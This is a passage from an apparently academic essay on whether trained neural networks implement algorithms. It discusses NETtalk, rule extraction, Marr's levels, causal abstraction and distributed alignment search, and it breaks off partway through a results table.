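The best-known network of this kind was NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described in 1987. It learned to read English text aloud. At each step it received seven letters and produced a code for the sound of the middle one, which a speech synthesiser could then pronounce. It needed the neighbouring letters because the sound of an English letter depends on its context. The "c" in "cat" sounds different from the "c" in "city", and a final "e" changes the vowel in "mad" to the one in "made". The network had 203 input units (29 for each of the seven positions), 80 hidden units between input and output, 26 output units, and 18,629 adjustable numbers. These numbers had random values at the start of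 training. Like Clark, Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, refuses to treat those random values as representations of anything.

After training the network, Sejnowski and Rosenberg listed 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat". For each pairing, they averaged each of the 80 hidden units' activity over all the occasions on which the network made it. They then used cluster analysis to join the most similar of the 79 resulting patterns into groups, and similar groups into larger ones, until all the patterns belonged to a single tree. The main division in the tree was between vowels and consonants, although the input code made all letters equally different from one another.

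They repeated the procedure with networks trained from different random starting values. The weights were completely different, but the trees differed only in some details.

One description therefore holds for all the copies, which is the generality classicists wanted, but there are two reasons to be cautious about calling it an algorithm. First, the tree shows which internal states resemble each other, but not how the network gets from seven letters to a state or from a state to a sound. Second, Clark himself warned, in Green's summary, against taking such statistical analyses for the "real" explanation, since they miss facts about how the system changes over time.

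The agreement between the copies may also come from the task. Most of NETtalk's output units stood for features of speech such as voicing or the height of a vowel, so the correct answers Sejnowski and Rosenberg gave every copy already represented vowels as similar to each other. Any network that learned those answers might group its states similarly, whatever steps it used. Training copies with an arbitrary code for the sounds would help test this, because if the same tree appeared again, the output code could not be its source.

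*Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* (Bullinaria, 1994) applies cluster analysis and three other statistical methods to a later network of this type. Like probing, these methods do not show whether the network uses what they find.

Stich raised a further problem about the word "representation". Clark's discussion suggests that a network represents a pattern by the activity of its hidden units, which changes gradually during training. Does the network begin to represent vowels at some particular step, or does it represent them better and better? When it pronounces a word wrongly, has it misrepresented a letter or correctly represented something slightly different? Stich complained that connectionists constantly made claims about representation but never said what they meant by it. He also reported William Ramsey's suspicion that their explanations did not need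 the notion. If Ramsey was right, "vowel" is a convenient name for a branch of the tree, and an algorithm stated in terms of vowels would be the analyst's summary.

### Rules inside a logic network

Michael Dawson, István Berkeley and their colleagues claimed to find rules in a trained network, where NETtalk's analysts had found groups of states. They used a task from William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, in which a network has to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. For example, "If A then B; A; therefore B" is valid, and "If A then B; B; therefore A" is not. We can tell before training, as Berkeley points out in *Connectionism Reconsidered*, that any successful network must respond to the main connective, because the step from "not A" to "B" is valid after "A or B" but invalid after "if A then B".

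In 1995 the group published a way of reading such a network. For each hidden unit, they plotted one dot for every argument in the set, placed according to how active the unit was on that argument. The dots fell into separate bands. The arguments in a band shared properties, such as having the same connective, so the researchers could say what activity in that band meant. By noting which bands the units fell into for each type of argument, they could write rules for the network's decisions. Many of these were close to the rules of natural deduction, the standard textbook system for proving conclusions step by step.

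Dawson, Medler and Berkeley (1997), in *PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations*, concluded that the inside of a network can look very classical, and that the theory that comes from interpreting it can't be dismissed as a mere implementation. Berkeley's essay gives a reason to accept both conclusions. Training doesn't constrain which properties the hidden units detect, except that they must solve the problem. Researchers learn to prefer elegant solutions and tend not to think of clumsy ones, so a network may arrive at a method that no theorist would have proposed.

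Whether the second conclusion follows depends on what "mere implementation" means. In a historical sense, a network is an implementation if somebody built it to run an existing symbolic theory. The logic network isn't one in that sense, since nobody gave it the rules. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint was about how the two levels are related, whichever came first. If rules over symbols fully explain what the network does, then its units implement those rules, even if researchers learned the rules by studying the units. A new set of rules would be a new classical theory. The group could fairly claim that networks are a source of such theories, which is a real contribution to psychology, but the units would still belong to the implementation level, as Fodor and Pylyshyn argued.

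To get further, they would need cases where the rules are only approximately true of the network. That is Smolensky's position, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the network looks classical. The sharper the bands and the better the rules fit, the stronger the case that the network implements them.

It is also unclear how much "close to natural deduction" establishes. Berkeley borrows Pylyshyn's distinction between weak equivalence, where two systems give the same answers, and strong equivalence, where they reach them by the same algorithm. His example is multiplication. One way to multiply 13 by 12 is to keep halving 13, ignoring remainders, and keep doubling 12, which gives 13, 6, 3, 1 beside 12, 24, 48, 96. Adding the doubled numbers beside odd ones gives 12 + 48 + 96 = 156. The school method gives the same answer by different steps, so the two methods are only weakly equivalent.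 A network that judges every argument in the set correctly is weakly equivalent to a logic textbook, and we can only find out whether the equivalence is strong by examining the network's internal workings.

Berkeley wonders whether the traditional rules might be the only way to determine validity, but one can also list the four combinations of true and false for A and B and check whether any of them makes the premises true and the conclusion false. This alternative makes the group's finding more informative, because the task alone didn't force the network to resemble natural deduction. The encoding may have encouraged the resemblance, though. Someone has to turn an argument into numbers before a network can read it, and a code that gives the connective and each letter a separate place already marks out the logical form. A rule the network learned only because it suited this set of arguments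 would probably fail on longer ones, so testing it on those would be a reasonable check.

### Horgan and Tienson on levels without a program

Everyone discussed so far agreed that there is some algorithm at the middle level, but disagreed about its vocabulary and how fine-grained it is. Horgan and Tienson (1993), in *Levels of Description in Nonclassical Cognitive Science*, questioned whether there is one. They argued that Marr's account of levels reflects basic assumptions of classical cognitive science, and that connectionism suggests alternatives. Describing a system at Marr's middle level means identifying the algorithm it uses, which presupposes that it uses one.

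Terence Horgan and John Tienson kept three levels but changed what belongs at each. The top level describes how one cognitive state leads to another, such as how a person's beliefs and wishes lead to a decision. The bottom level is still the physical system. The middle level can be any suitable kind of mathematics. For a network, it could be a dynamical system, which consists of a space where each point is a possible state of all the units, and equations that determine how the state changes. A program that applies rules to representations is then a special case that fits conventional computers and possibly nothing else.

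Horgan and Tienson had a positive reason for thinking that human cognition falls outside the special case. Suppose someone has to decide whether to lend money to a friend. She generally lends to friends who pay her back, but not if she is short of money herself, unless the friend's need is desperate, and so on. They doubted that anyone could complete such a list and turn it into a program. They thought that psychological generalisations have exceptions that are neither breakdowns nor covered by a further rule. In a network, many considerations can affect the state at once, and the equations determine the resulting state without using a rule about lending.

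Smolensky's answer also meets the objection that a trained network follows a program because a processor executes its arithmetic. The instructions in that program refer to weights, not to friends or money. Small networks raise a harder objection. The network that adds modulo 113 can receive only a limited number of pairs, so a table listing the answer to each is a program that gets every case right, and its entries refer to the numbers themselves. The claim that a system follows no program therefore has to mean that no program captures its transitions in rules more general than a list of cases. Nobody can establish that just by pointing out that the system is a network. The researchers who studied the adding network reported such general rules, based on Fourier transforms, but no one has written down comparable rules for most of what a large language model does. On Horgan and Tienson's scheme,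 both networks have a middle level, and researchers have to find out separately for each whether that level contains an algorithm.

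## What training specifies and what it leaves open

Engineers don't write a trained network's algorithm, but the examples and scoring formula they choose look much like a statement of what it should compute. One could therefore hold that training specifies Marr's computational level and leaves only the algorithmic level unspecified. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) takes a similar view of the brain. It proposes guessing the objective that a neuron or small circuit is optimising, working out how the connections would change if the guess were right, and comparing this with how they actually change. An objective that passed this test would correspond to Marr's computational level. Nobody has to guess an artificial network's objective, because it is in the training code.

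### A finite list of examples

*Machine Learning models as Mathematics* describes supervised learning as fitting a function to a finite set of inputs paired with outcomes. The function also gives outputs for inputs outside the set.

The network that learned addition modulo 113 trained on about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs. Any function that gives the right sums for those pairs gets a perfect training score, whatever it outputs for the other 8,939. Each of the remaining pairs has 113 possible answers, so 113⁸⁹³⁹ functions fit the training pairs perfectly, a number with more than 18,000 digits. Addition is only one of them, and the training score doesn't rank it above the rest. Something else must have led the network to addition, presumably its architecture, the learning rule and any penalty on large weights.

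Nanda and colleagues knew that they wanted addition and could check the network for it on the remaining pairs, but that knowledge wasn't part of the score. Even in this simple case, the computational level could therefore be either the task the researchers had in mind, which covers every pair, or the score they used, which covers fewer than a third.

The gap is wider for language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions this serves, such as describing the world accurately. Othello-GPT shows how the two can differ. Its makers trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello and never gave it the rules or a picture of the board, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) recounts. The training objective penalises the model for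 giving probability to a legal move if the recorded player chose a different one, although the rules allow both. Yet probes could read the contents of all 64 squares from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, so the model had picked up information about the board, which is not part of its objective. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it plausible that such a model has to learn the rules because this is the most efficient way to predict moves. If so, efficiency explains the result, since a large enough network could also have lowered its training error by memorising the games.

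### Four wrong sums

Suppose a network adds any two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and gets 9,996 of the 10,000 pairs right. On the other four, its answer is ten too small, as if it had dropped the carry. For example, it gives 75 for 38 + 47. The engineers wanted sums, so these four answers are wrong, but it is harder to say whether the network made an error in following its method. It may follow the school method of adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens, and make an error on four pairs. Or it may correctly follow a messier method that includes a list of four pairs for which it ignores the carry.

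Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network with the same problem. The network must decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, sameness or difference. The correct answer is yes for two circles and two stars, and no for two circles followed by a star and a cross. A simple algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Suppose that one pair of different objects puts the network into the state it normally enters for identical ones, and the final answer is wrong. We would naturally say that the state misrepresents the objects as the same and that this explains the error. But a second algorithm with the exception built in would match the network exactly, so by the strict definition of implementation that Geiger and colleagues propose, the network implements the second algorithm.

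Under the second algorithm, the state means something like "the same, or that one odd pair", and it was accurate. An analyst who always preferred the exact algorithm could explain away every mistake by any network like this. Many philosophers hold that a state can represent something only if it could also misrepresent it, so this analyst would struggle to say that any state represents a carry or anything else. Geiger and colleagues conclude that whether a state between input and output can misrepresent something seems to depend on whether we sometimes prefer a less accurate algorithm to a more accurate one.

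They suggest two reasons for such a preference. A larger system containing the network might treat the wrong answer as an error and push the network towards the simple algorithm, which would then serve as an ideal. The simple algorithm might also better predict the network's behaviour in new cases.

The training data determine how far the first reason applies to the four wrong sums. If 38 + 47 was in the training set, gradient descent was pushing the network towards 85 but hadn't finished. If the pair wasn't in the set, the network's wrong answer to it never added to the training loss. Once the weights are fixed, only people can correct the network's answers.

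Prediction is a better guide, because the two methods differ in what they predict beyond the original 10,000 pairs. If engineers extend the network to three-digit numbers, the school method predicts 385 for 138 + 247, while a list of four two-digit pairs predicts nothing. If the network loses the carry here too, and again in 338 + 447, the four errors were signs of a general quirk, and the algorithm should include a rule describing it. Geiger and colleagues stress that researchers nearly always have only a small sample of what a system does. Many of the tasks that interest them, such as summarising a text, have no complete list of instances.

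Interchange interventions wouldn't decide between the two methods. A researcher could copy the carry from another sum into the run on 38 + 47, watch the answer change from 75 to 85, and so trace the wrong answer to whatever computes the carry. But the answer would change under either method, since they differ only in whether the missing carry was a slip.

### Whether training gives parts their functions

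A heart can malfunction although nobody designed it. Many philosophers explain this by the heart's history. Its function is to pump blood because natural selection kept hearts that pumped. Ruth Millikan applied this idea to mental representation in 1984. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains that her approach was meant to solve what Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If a horse in poor light sets off the brain state that dogs usually set off, why does the state represent a dog, and not "a dog or a badly lit horse"? On Millikan's approach, the state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. If some brain activity helped ancestral frogs survive by carrying information about flies, it represents flies in today's frogs, and it misrepresents when something else sets it off.

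Networks have no ancestors of this kind, but in Nicholas Shea's more recent theory, functions can also come from learning. Landau and Keren present the theory as a response to Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that lightning creates by accident. Shea accepts that Swampman's states would represent nothing definite at first, but they could come to represent something definite as Swampman acted, received feedback and settled into successful habits. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the training of language models meets the demand for a selective process. Gradient descent calculates a direction for every weight, whereas natural selection, like Thompson's search for a circuit, keeps the better of many random variants. This difference seems minor, since in both cases a part can have its present form because of what its earlier forms achieved.

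On this proposal, training history could do the job that the HP-35's specification did. If training shaped some part of the adding network because signalling the carry lowered the error, then signalling the carry is that part's function. In that case, the part malfunctions on 38 + 47, and the network runs the school method with faults.

The finite data again cause a problem. If the four pairs were missing from the training set, then "signal the carry" and "signal the carry except on those four pairs" worked equally well throughout training. History then gives no reason to prefer either as the function, so the disjunction problem returns for exactly the cases that training didn't cover. One could choose the simpler function, but that choice would rest on simplicity rather than history.

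The stage of training also matters for a language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting tokens gives a model no standard that concerns the world outside text. They find one in a later stage, in which people rank the model's answers for qualities such as truthfulness and engineers adjust the weights to suit the rankings. A chatbot that repeats a popular myth may be predicting text well even though it would rank poorly for truthfulness.

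*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) bases functions on use instead of history. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is the chatbot's function, whatever its training rewarded. The philosopher Hurshman objected in 2024 that intentions like the company's can't give functions to the parts of an opaque network, because engineers have no beliefs about what the parts do. The paper responds with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist cracking. It argues that forming these plates was the minerals' function, even though the Romans knew nothing about them, because it helped the concrete serve its purpose.

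By this standard the four wrong sums are malfunctions, whether or not the pairs were in the training set, because people use the network to add. The drawback is that the network's function then depends on who is using it. If a teacher gave the same network to a class as a puzzle in which students had to find the wrong sums, the lost carry would serve a purpose, even though the network's arithmetic would not have changed.

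We can't tell from a network's history or use what steps it follows. A part can contribute to adding by signalling a carry only if the network adds by carrying, and the network studied by Nanda and colleagues doesn't. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a related difficulty for theories like Millikan's. These theories explain what a state represents in a system whose later processes already use that state in an organised way, but a network starts with random weights, so training has to produce this organisation too. Researchers therefore have to find out how a network's parts work together before they can ask which departures are faults. It seems possible to find out how the parts work together even if the network has no training history. If an engineer drew random weights that happened to equal the trained ones, the network would add in the same steps, although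 training had not given its parts a function.

### Programs without a short algorithm

Both methods for the four wrong sums fit on a page. A large network might have no algorithm that short. Seiller (2026) makes this possibility precise in *Mathematical Informatics*.

Seiller defines an algorithm as a finite diagram of states joined by arrows, each naming an operation. A program implements the algorithm if we can build it by replacing each arrow with a smaller program that performs the named operation. For example, Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly taking remainders. Given 48 and 18, it divides 48 by 18, which leaves 12, then 18 by 12, which leaves 6, then 12 by 6, which leaves nothing, so the answer is 6. A program can find each remainder by repeated subtraction or in some other way. If it subtracts, it implements both the algorithm in which finding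 a remainder is a single operation and a finer one in which each subtraction is an operation. One program can therefore implement many algorithms, as we would expect from McClamrock's many layers.

A network's complete sequence of matrices also fits this definition. Seiller considers such a description uninformative, because algorithms are supposed to be descriptions that people can understand and pass on, and so adds a limit on length. Let f be a function that grows more slowly than n, in the sense that f(n)/n approaches zero as n grows. A program P has an *f-succinct algorithm* if it implements some algorithm A for which

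size(A) ≤ f(size(P)).

If f(n) is the square root of n, a program of a million symbols needs an algorithm of at most a thousand.

Seiller uses a counting argument to prove that the share of programs of size n with a succinct algorithm tends to zero as n grows. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(f(n)+1) strings of f(n) bits or less. If a fixed procedure turns each short description into one program, short descriptions can account for less than a fraction 2^(f(n)+1−n) of the programs. With n = 100 and f(n) = 10, that is less than 2⁻⁸⁹. The procedure has to be fixed because otherwise a single arrow labelled "do whatever this program does" would be a succinct algorithm for every program. Seiller concludes that we shouldn't expect succinct algorithms for networks with generic weights, meaning weights without special structure.

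### Explaining the training instead

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) raises a similar doubt by comparing games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, and any short list would leave out much that a strong player needs. Recognising everyday objects may be just as hard to reduce to a few rules. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song has red ones, and these facts don't follow from any general principle. At the time, researchers couldn't readily compress image-classifying networks to fewer than about 100,000 parameters, and the compressed networks were no easier to understand.

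Lillicrap and Kording therefore proposed to explain a network by its objective, architecture and learning rule. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. People who understand the code can change it and build other networks, whereas the weights alone are of little use beyond the task they already perform. They recommended that neuroscientists likewise ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works. They also doubted the comparison with gases that Smolensky had found helpful, because atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry effects from early in life.

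Their proposal explains a good deal about why networks of some kind succeed at a task, but it doesn't describe those networks at the algorithmic level. Anyone with the code, data and random starting values used to train the network that adds modulo 113 could in principle repeat the training and get the same weights. Together, these are a very short description of the weights, but like the weights, they don't show how the network adds. If one copy of a network gets 38 + 47 wrong and another, trained from different starting values, gets it right, the code and data they share can't explain the difference.

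The facts about balloons are also weaker evidence against short algorithms than they seem. A telephone directory is long and can't be compressed much, but the procedure for finding a name in it by repeatedly halving the pages takes only a few lines. Likewise, the two attention heads that continue A B C A B follow the same steps for any tokens. A language model could combine short procedures like these with an enormous store of facts. Lillicrap and Kording did leave room for what they called an intermediate language for describing trained networks, but their test for it was demanding, since people would have to be able to use it to write a powerful network directly, without training.

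### Why a trained network may be an exception

Seiller's theorem is about the share of all programs, and gradient descent doesn't choose among programs at random. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that training data come from a world with regularities. For example, an equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce the whole motion of an ideal pendulum. A network that does well on new inputs must have learned some such regularity, so we can expect it to contain structure that a shorter description could capture. If engineers shuffle the answers in the training data, a network can memorise them but has nothing general to learn.

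Geiger and colleagues add that people and networks both tend to generalise as though they preferred short descriptions, and they cite suggestive evidence that networks begin to generalise as algorithmic structure replaces memorised answers. Seiller's conclusions are compatible with this. Seiller expects that if trained networks do have succinct algorithms, we could describe those algorithms from the training data, without referring to the kind of machine that runs them.

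Given this reply, we can't infer from the theorem alone that a particular trained network has no succinct algorithm. The network may still lack one, because a simple function can have a complicated implementation. The rule for addition takes one line, but a network could in principle reach the right sums through thousands of partial shortcuts that overlap and correct one another's errors.

A short algorithm might also be impossible for people to follow, just as a compressed file is shorter than the original but harder to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a network's computation but that humans could not understand with any amount of effort or explanation. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is a conjecture that such concepts aren't a serious obstacle. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of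 an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge. In its weak form, this holds only for most of the important behaviour. Both forms apply to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave to future work to define. They offer no arguments that the principle is true and invite others to make it precise and then prove or refute it.

They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form holds, but the field's need for the principle isn't evidence that it is true. The adding network is a favourable case, since mathematicians had known about Fourier transforms for two centuries before anyone found them in the network. Unfavourable evidence would be harder to recognise. When researchers fail to understand a network, its concepts may be alien, or nobody may have thought of the right explanation yet. The strong form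 allows people as much time as they need, as well as memory aids and other tools, so no failure so far could refute it.

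## What it takes for a network to implement an algorithm

A network's training history doesn't reveal the steps the network follows, so a claim that it implements an algorithm has to rest on how the finished network works. Philosophers thinking about brains proposed a definition of implementation based on how a system works, and later researchers made it exact enough to test on trained networks.

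### Chalmers on causal structure

The basic idea comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposed in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993) that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure.

For example, a turnstile's algorithm has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks the turnstile, and a push locks it again. The bolt of a real turnstile can be in countless slightly different positions, so we sort them by whether they count as locked or unlocked. The turnstile implements the algorithm if a coin reliably moves the bolt from any locked position to some unlocked one, and the mechanism follows the algorithm's other rules in the same way.

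The word "reliably" matters because an implementation has to get right even the transitions that never come up. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that almost any object implements every simple algorithm of this type, because we can list the object's physical states over ten minutes and label each one as the state the algorithm requires at that moment. Chalmers answered that such labels only describe what the object happened to do in those ten minutes.

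Chalmers wanted the system's parts to match the algorithm's variables as well. A counter that runs from 00 to 99 has a hundred states, but we normally describe it with one variable for the tens, another for the ones, and a rule that the tens go up when the ones pass from 9 to 0. A machine implements that description only if it has something separate for each variable and the two interact according to the rule. An algorithm with a thousand variables of ten values each sets at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such conditions, so hardly any system would meet them by accident. Chalmers thought it natural for each variable to have its own physical region but allowed that there might be alternatives.

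This definition doesn't mention a designer or what the states mean. Engineers make a machine run a program by giving it the right causal organisation, and a machine that came to have the same organisation in some other way would also implement the program. Chalmers also accepted that one system implements many computations at once, none of which is "the" computation it performs. On his view, whether it implements a particular one is still an objective question.

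### Causal models and abstraction

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues replace the mirror metaphor with a mathematical condition. They start from causal models, which consist of variables, the possible values of each variable, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables.

Their example is again the task of judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. If each object is simply 0 or 1, the simple algorithm for it has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, and three mechanisms:

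B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0
B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0
C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair differs and the second matches, so B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1 and C = 0. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a fixed value. If we hold B₂ at 0, C becomes 1, and changing A₃ or A₄ no longer affects C. A neural network is also a causal model, with its activations as the variables and each unit's calculation as a mechanism.

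To compare the two, a researcher assigns each variable X of the algorithm its own set of activations, so that no activation belongs to two variables. Some activations may belong to none. For each X, the researcher also chooses a function that turns the values of those activations into a value of X. Several patterns of activation may count as the same value. These choices together give a function τ, which translates a state of the whole network into a state of the algorithm, and a function ω, which does the same for interventions. The algorithm H is a *constructive abstraction* of the network L if

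τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω can translate. Run(L, i) is the state that the network reaches after intervention i.

The equation requires two routes to end in the same state. On the first, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the second, we translate the intervention and run the algorithm. When the end states match, mathematicians say that the routes commute. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call a general form of this equation the fundamental rule of abstraction. They add that there are several closely related versions and no consensus on when to use each.

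### A network that satisfies the condition

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to illustrate the condition. It has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output, y. In the matrices below, each column holds the incoming weights of one unit, and every unit replaces a negative sum with zero.

```
        1  -1   0   0            1  -1   1   0             1
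W1  =  -1   1   0   0     W2  =  1  -1   1   0     W3  =   1
        0   0   1  -1           -1   1   0   1           -0.99
        0   0  -1   1           -1   1   0   1           -0.99
```

The paper mistakenly omits the minus signs from the last two weights. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller version of the example, in which the output formula subtracts the terms with these weights.

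The first hidden layer has four units, h₁ to h₄. The first two compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, with negative results set to zero. If x₁ and x₂ match, both units are 0, and if they differ, one of the units is 1. So we assign h₁ and h₂ to B₁ and count B₁ as 1 when the two units are equal. We assign h₃ and h₄ to B₂ in the same way. We assign the output y to C and count C as 1 when y is 0. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

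The table shows the network on two inputs, followed by an interchange intervention that runs the first input with h₁ and h₂ copied from the second.

| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | Second hidden layer | Final sum | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 with the copied units | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

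In the first input, the items in each pair differ, so both pairs have the same relation and the right answer is 1. The copied units carry the information that the items in a pair match. In the algorithm, the same swap sets B₁ to 1 and leaves B₂ at 0, so C should change from 1 to 0, as it does in the network.

To cover every other swap, let a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₃ + h₄. The final sum is |a − b| − 0.99(a + b). However we swap the two pairs of units, a and b are each 0 or 1. The sum is 0 when both are 0, −1.98 when both are 1, and 0.01 when they differ, so y is positive exactly when B₁ and B₂ differ. (With plus signs, the case where both pairs differ would give 1.98 and the wrong answer.) This argument depends only on the weights, so it would also hold if gradient descent had found them.

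### When units mix the variables

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a network that should answer yes only when both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs yes if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, and it gets all four inputs right. An obvious algorithm stores the two inputs separately and then checks that both are 1. Suppose h₁ stores the first input. We run the network on (0, 1) but replace h₁ with its value from a run on (1, 1). Under the algorithm, both stored inputs are now 1, so the output should be yes. But the network has h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so it outputs no.

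The swap fails because each unit mixes both inputs. The weights rotate the point (x₁, x₂) by 20 degrees, and rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees recovers the inputs as separate coordinates. If we rotate back, swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, the hidden state becomes 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs yes. The hidden state therefore has the structure the algorithm describes, but along directions rotated from the individual units.

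In this theory, a *translation* is any one-to-one redescription of a system's state in new variables, so it neither adds nor loses information. An algorithm is an *abstraction under translation* of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of that network. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues propose that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction under translation of that system.

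### A circuit without a second check

The same paper describes a circuit that is harder to classify. It does the task with the two pairs but computes the answer differently:

D₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0
D₂ = the final answer, computed from all four inputs in one step
C = D₂

No variable in this circuit records whether A₃ equals A₄, and D₁ has no effect on the output. We can still translate the circuit into the original algorithm by setting B₁ to D₁, and B₂ to 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, for example, D₁ and D₂ are both 0, so B₂ is 1, which is correct because the last two inputs match. The translation is one-to-one, because B₁ and B₂ determine D₁ and D₂.

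If every translation is acceptable, the circuit implements the algorithm, although the interventions look strange. To set B₁ to 1 without disturbing B₂, an experimenter has to fix D₁ at 1 and rewire D₂ so that it compares only A₃ with A₄. Geiger and colleagues point out that such operations give complete control over the circuit in the algorithm's terms, and that the experimenter can change either check without affecting the other. Someone who thinks implementation depends only on what would happen under interventions has little reason to demand more.

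But the rewired circuit compares A₃ with A₄ separately only because the experimenter added that comparison. This is a good reason to deny that the circuit contained the algorithm's second check before it was rewired. In the network with the 20-degree rotation, by contrast, the experimenter copied a value that the network had computed on another input and added no step.

Geiger and colleagues recognise the intuition that the circuit doesn't really follow the algorithm, and trace it to our standards for good explanations. They imagine a child who succeeds at the task with shapes and faces, and who can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she judges each pair separately and then compares the judgements, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows, because she only has to judge a pair of arrows instead of a pair of faces. We couldn't expect this of a child whose method resembled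 the circuit's. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept abstraction under translation as a minimal account of implementation, and hold that only some implementations explain much. On this account, "this network implements that algorithm" is a weaker claim than interpretability researchers usually intend.

One could instead tighten the definition. Lorenz and Tull propose a stronger relation in which each mechanism of the algorithm, not just the overall effect of interventions, corresponds to a piece of the lower-level system. A requirement like this would apparently exclude the circuit, because no piece of it does the second check. They leave open how often typical abstractions meet this requirement.

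### Searching for a translation

Large networks seldom satisfy the commuting condition exactly, so researchers measure how close they come. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

IIA = swaps with the predicted output ÷ all swaps tried

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as an average over a chosen distribution of interventions, so the score depends partly on which inputs a researcher draws. For example, a swap between two runs on the same input changes nothing, so a test made up only of such swaps would measure ordinary accuracy. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, guessing scores about 50%.

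They also explain that researchers usually run the network on an input and label the state of the chosen part with the value the algorithm's variable has on that input. This fails if two inputs produce the same state but different values of the variable. Otherwise the labels fit by definition, so the evidence that the network implements the algorithm has to come from the swaps.

With two hidden units, we can find the right rotation by looking at the weights. In a larger network we have to search for it, and Geiger and colleagues introduced a method for doing so in 2023, called distributed alignment search. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this kind of method a "what-then-where" strategy, because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for its variables in the network.

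1. The researcher freezes the trained network and chooses a layer, an algorithm and a number of dimensions for each of the algorithm's variables.
2. A matrix R rotates the layer's activations into new coordinates. R is the alignment map, and at first it is no better than a guess.
3. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, rotates both sets of activations, and copies the coordinates assigned to one variable from the source to the base.
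4. The inverse of R rotates the result back, and the rest of the network computes an output from it.
5. Gradient descent adjusts R, and nothing else, to bring that output closer to the algorithm's prediction for the same swap.

In symbols, the activations after the swap are

h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_base + P₁Rh_source)

where P₁ keeps only the coordinates assigned to the variable and P₀ keeps the rest. Steps 3 to 5 repeat over many pairs of inputs. Part of the space can remain unassigned, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this part as holding activity that is irrelevant to the behaviour. The original method leaves the number of dimensions to trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns this number as well, by giving each coordinate an adjustable weight between 0 and 1.

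### What the search found

Geiger and colleagues trained three-layer networks to compare the relations in two pairs of objects. Each object was a random list of numbers, and the networks answered perfectly even for objects that hadn't appeared in training. They then tested three algorithms that each solve the task. The first computes both relations before comparing them. The second computes only the relation in the left pair and leaves everything else to the last step. The third stores only the identity of the first object.

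They compared distributed alignment search with two methods that assign whole neurons to variables. One tried many groups of neighbouring neurons, and the other took the assignment of neurons closest to the learned rotation. These are the best scores in the first layer:

| Algorithm | Learned rotation | Groups of neurons | Neurons closest to the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
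| Left relation only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
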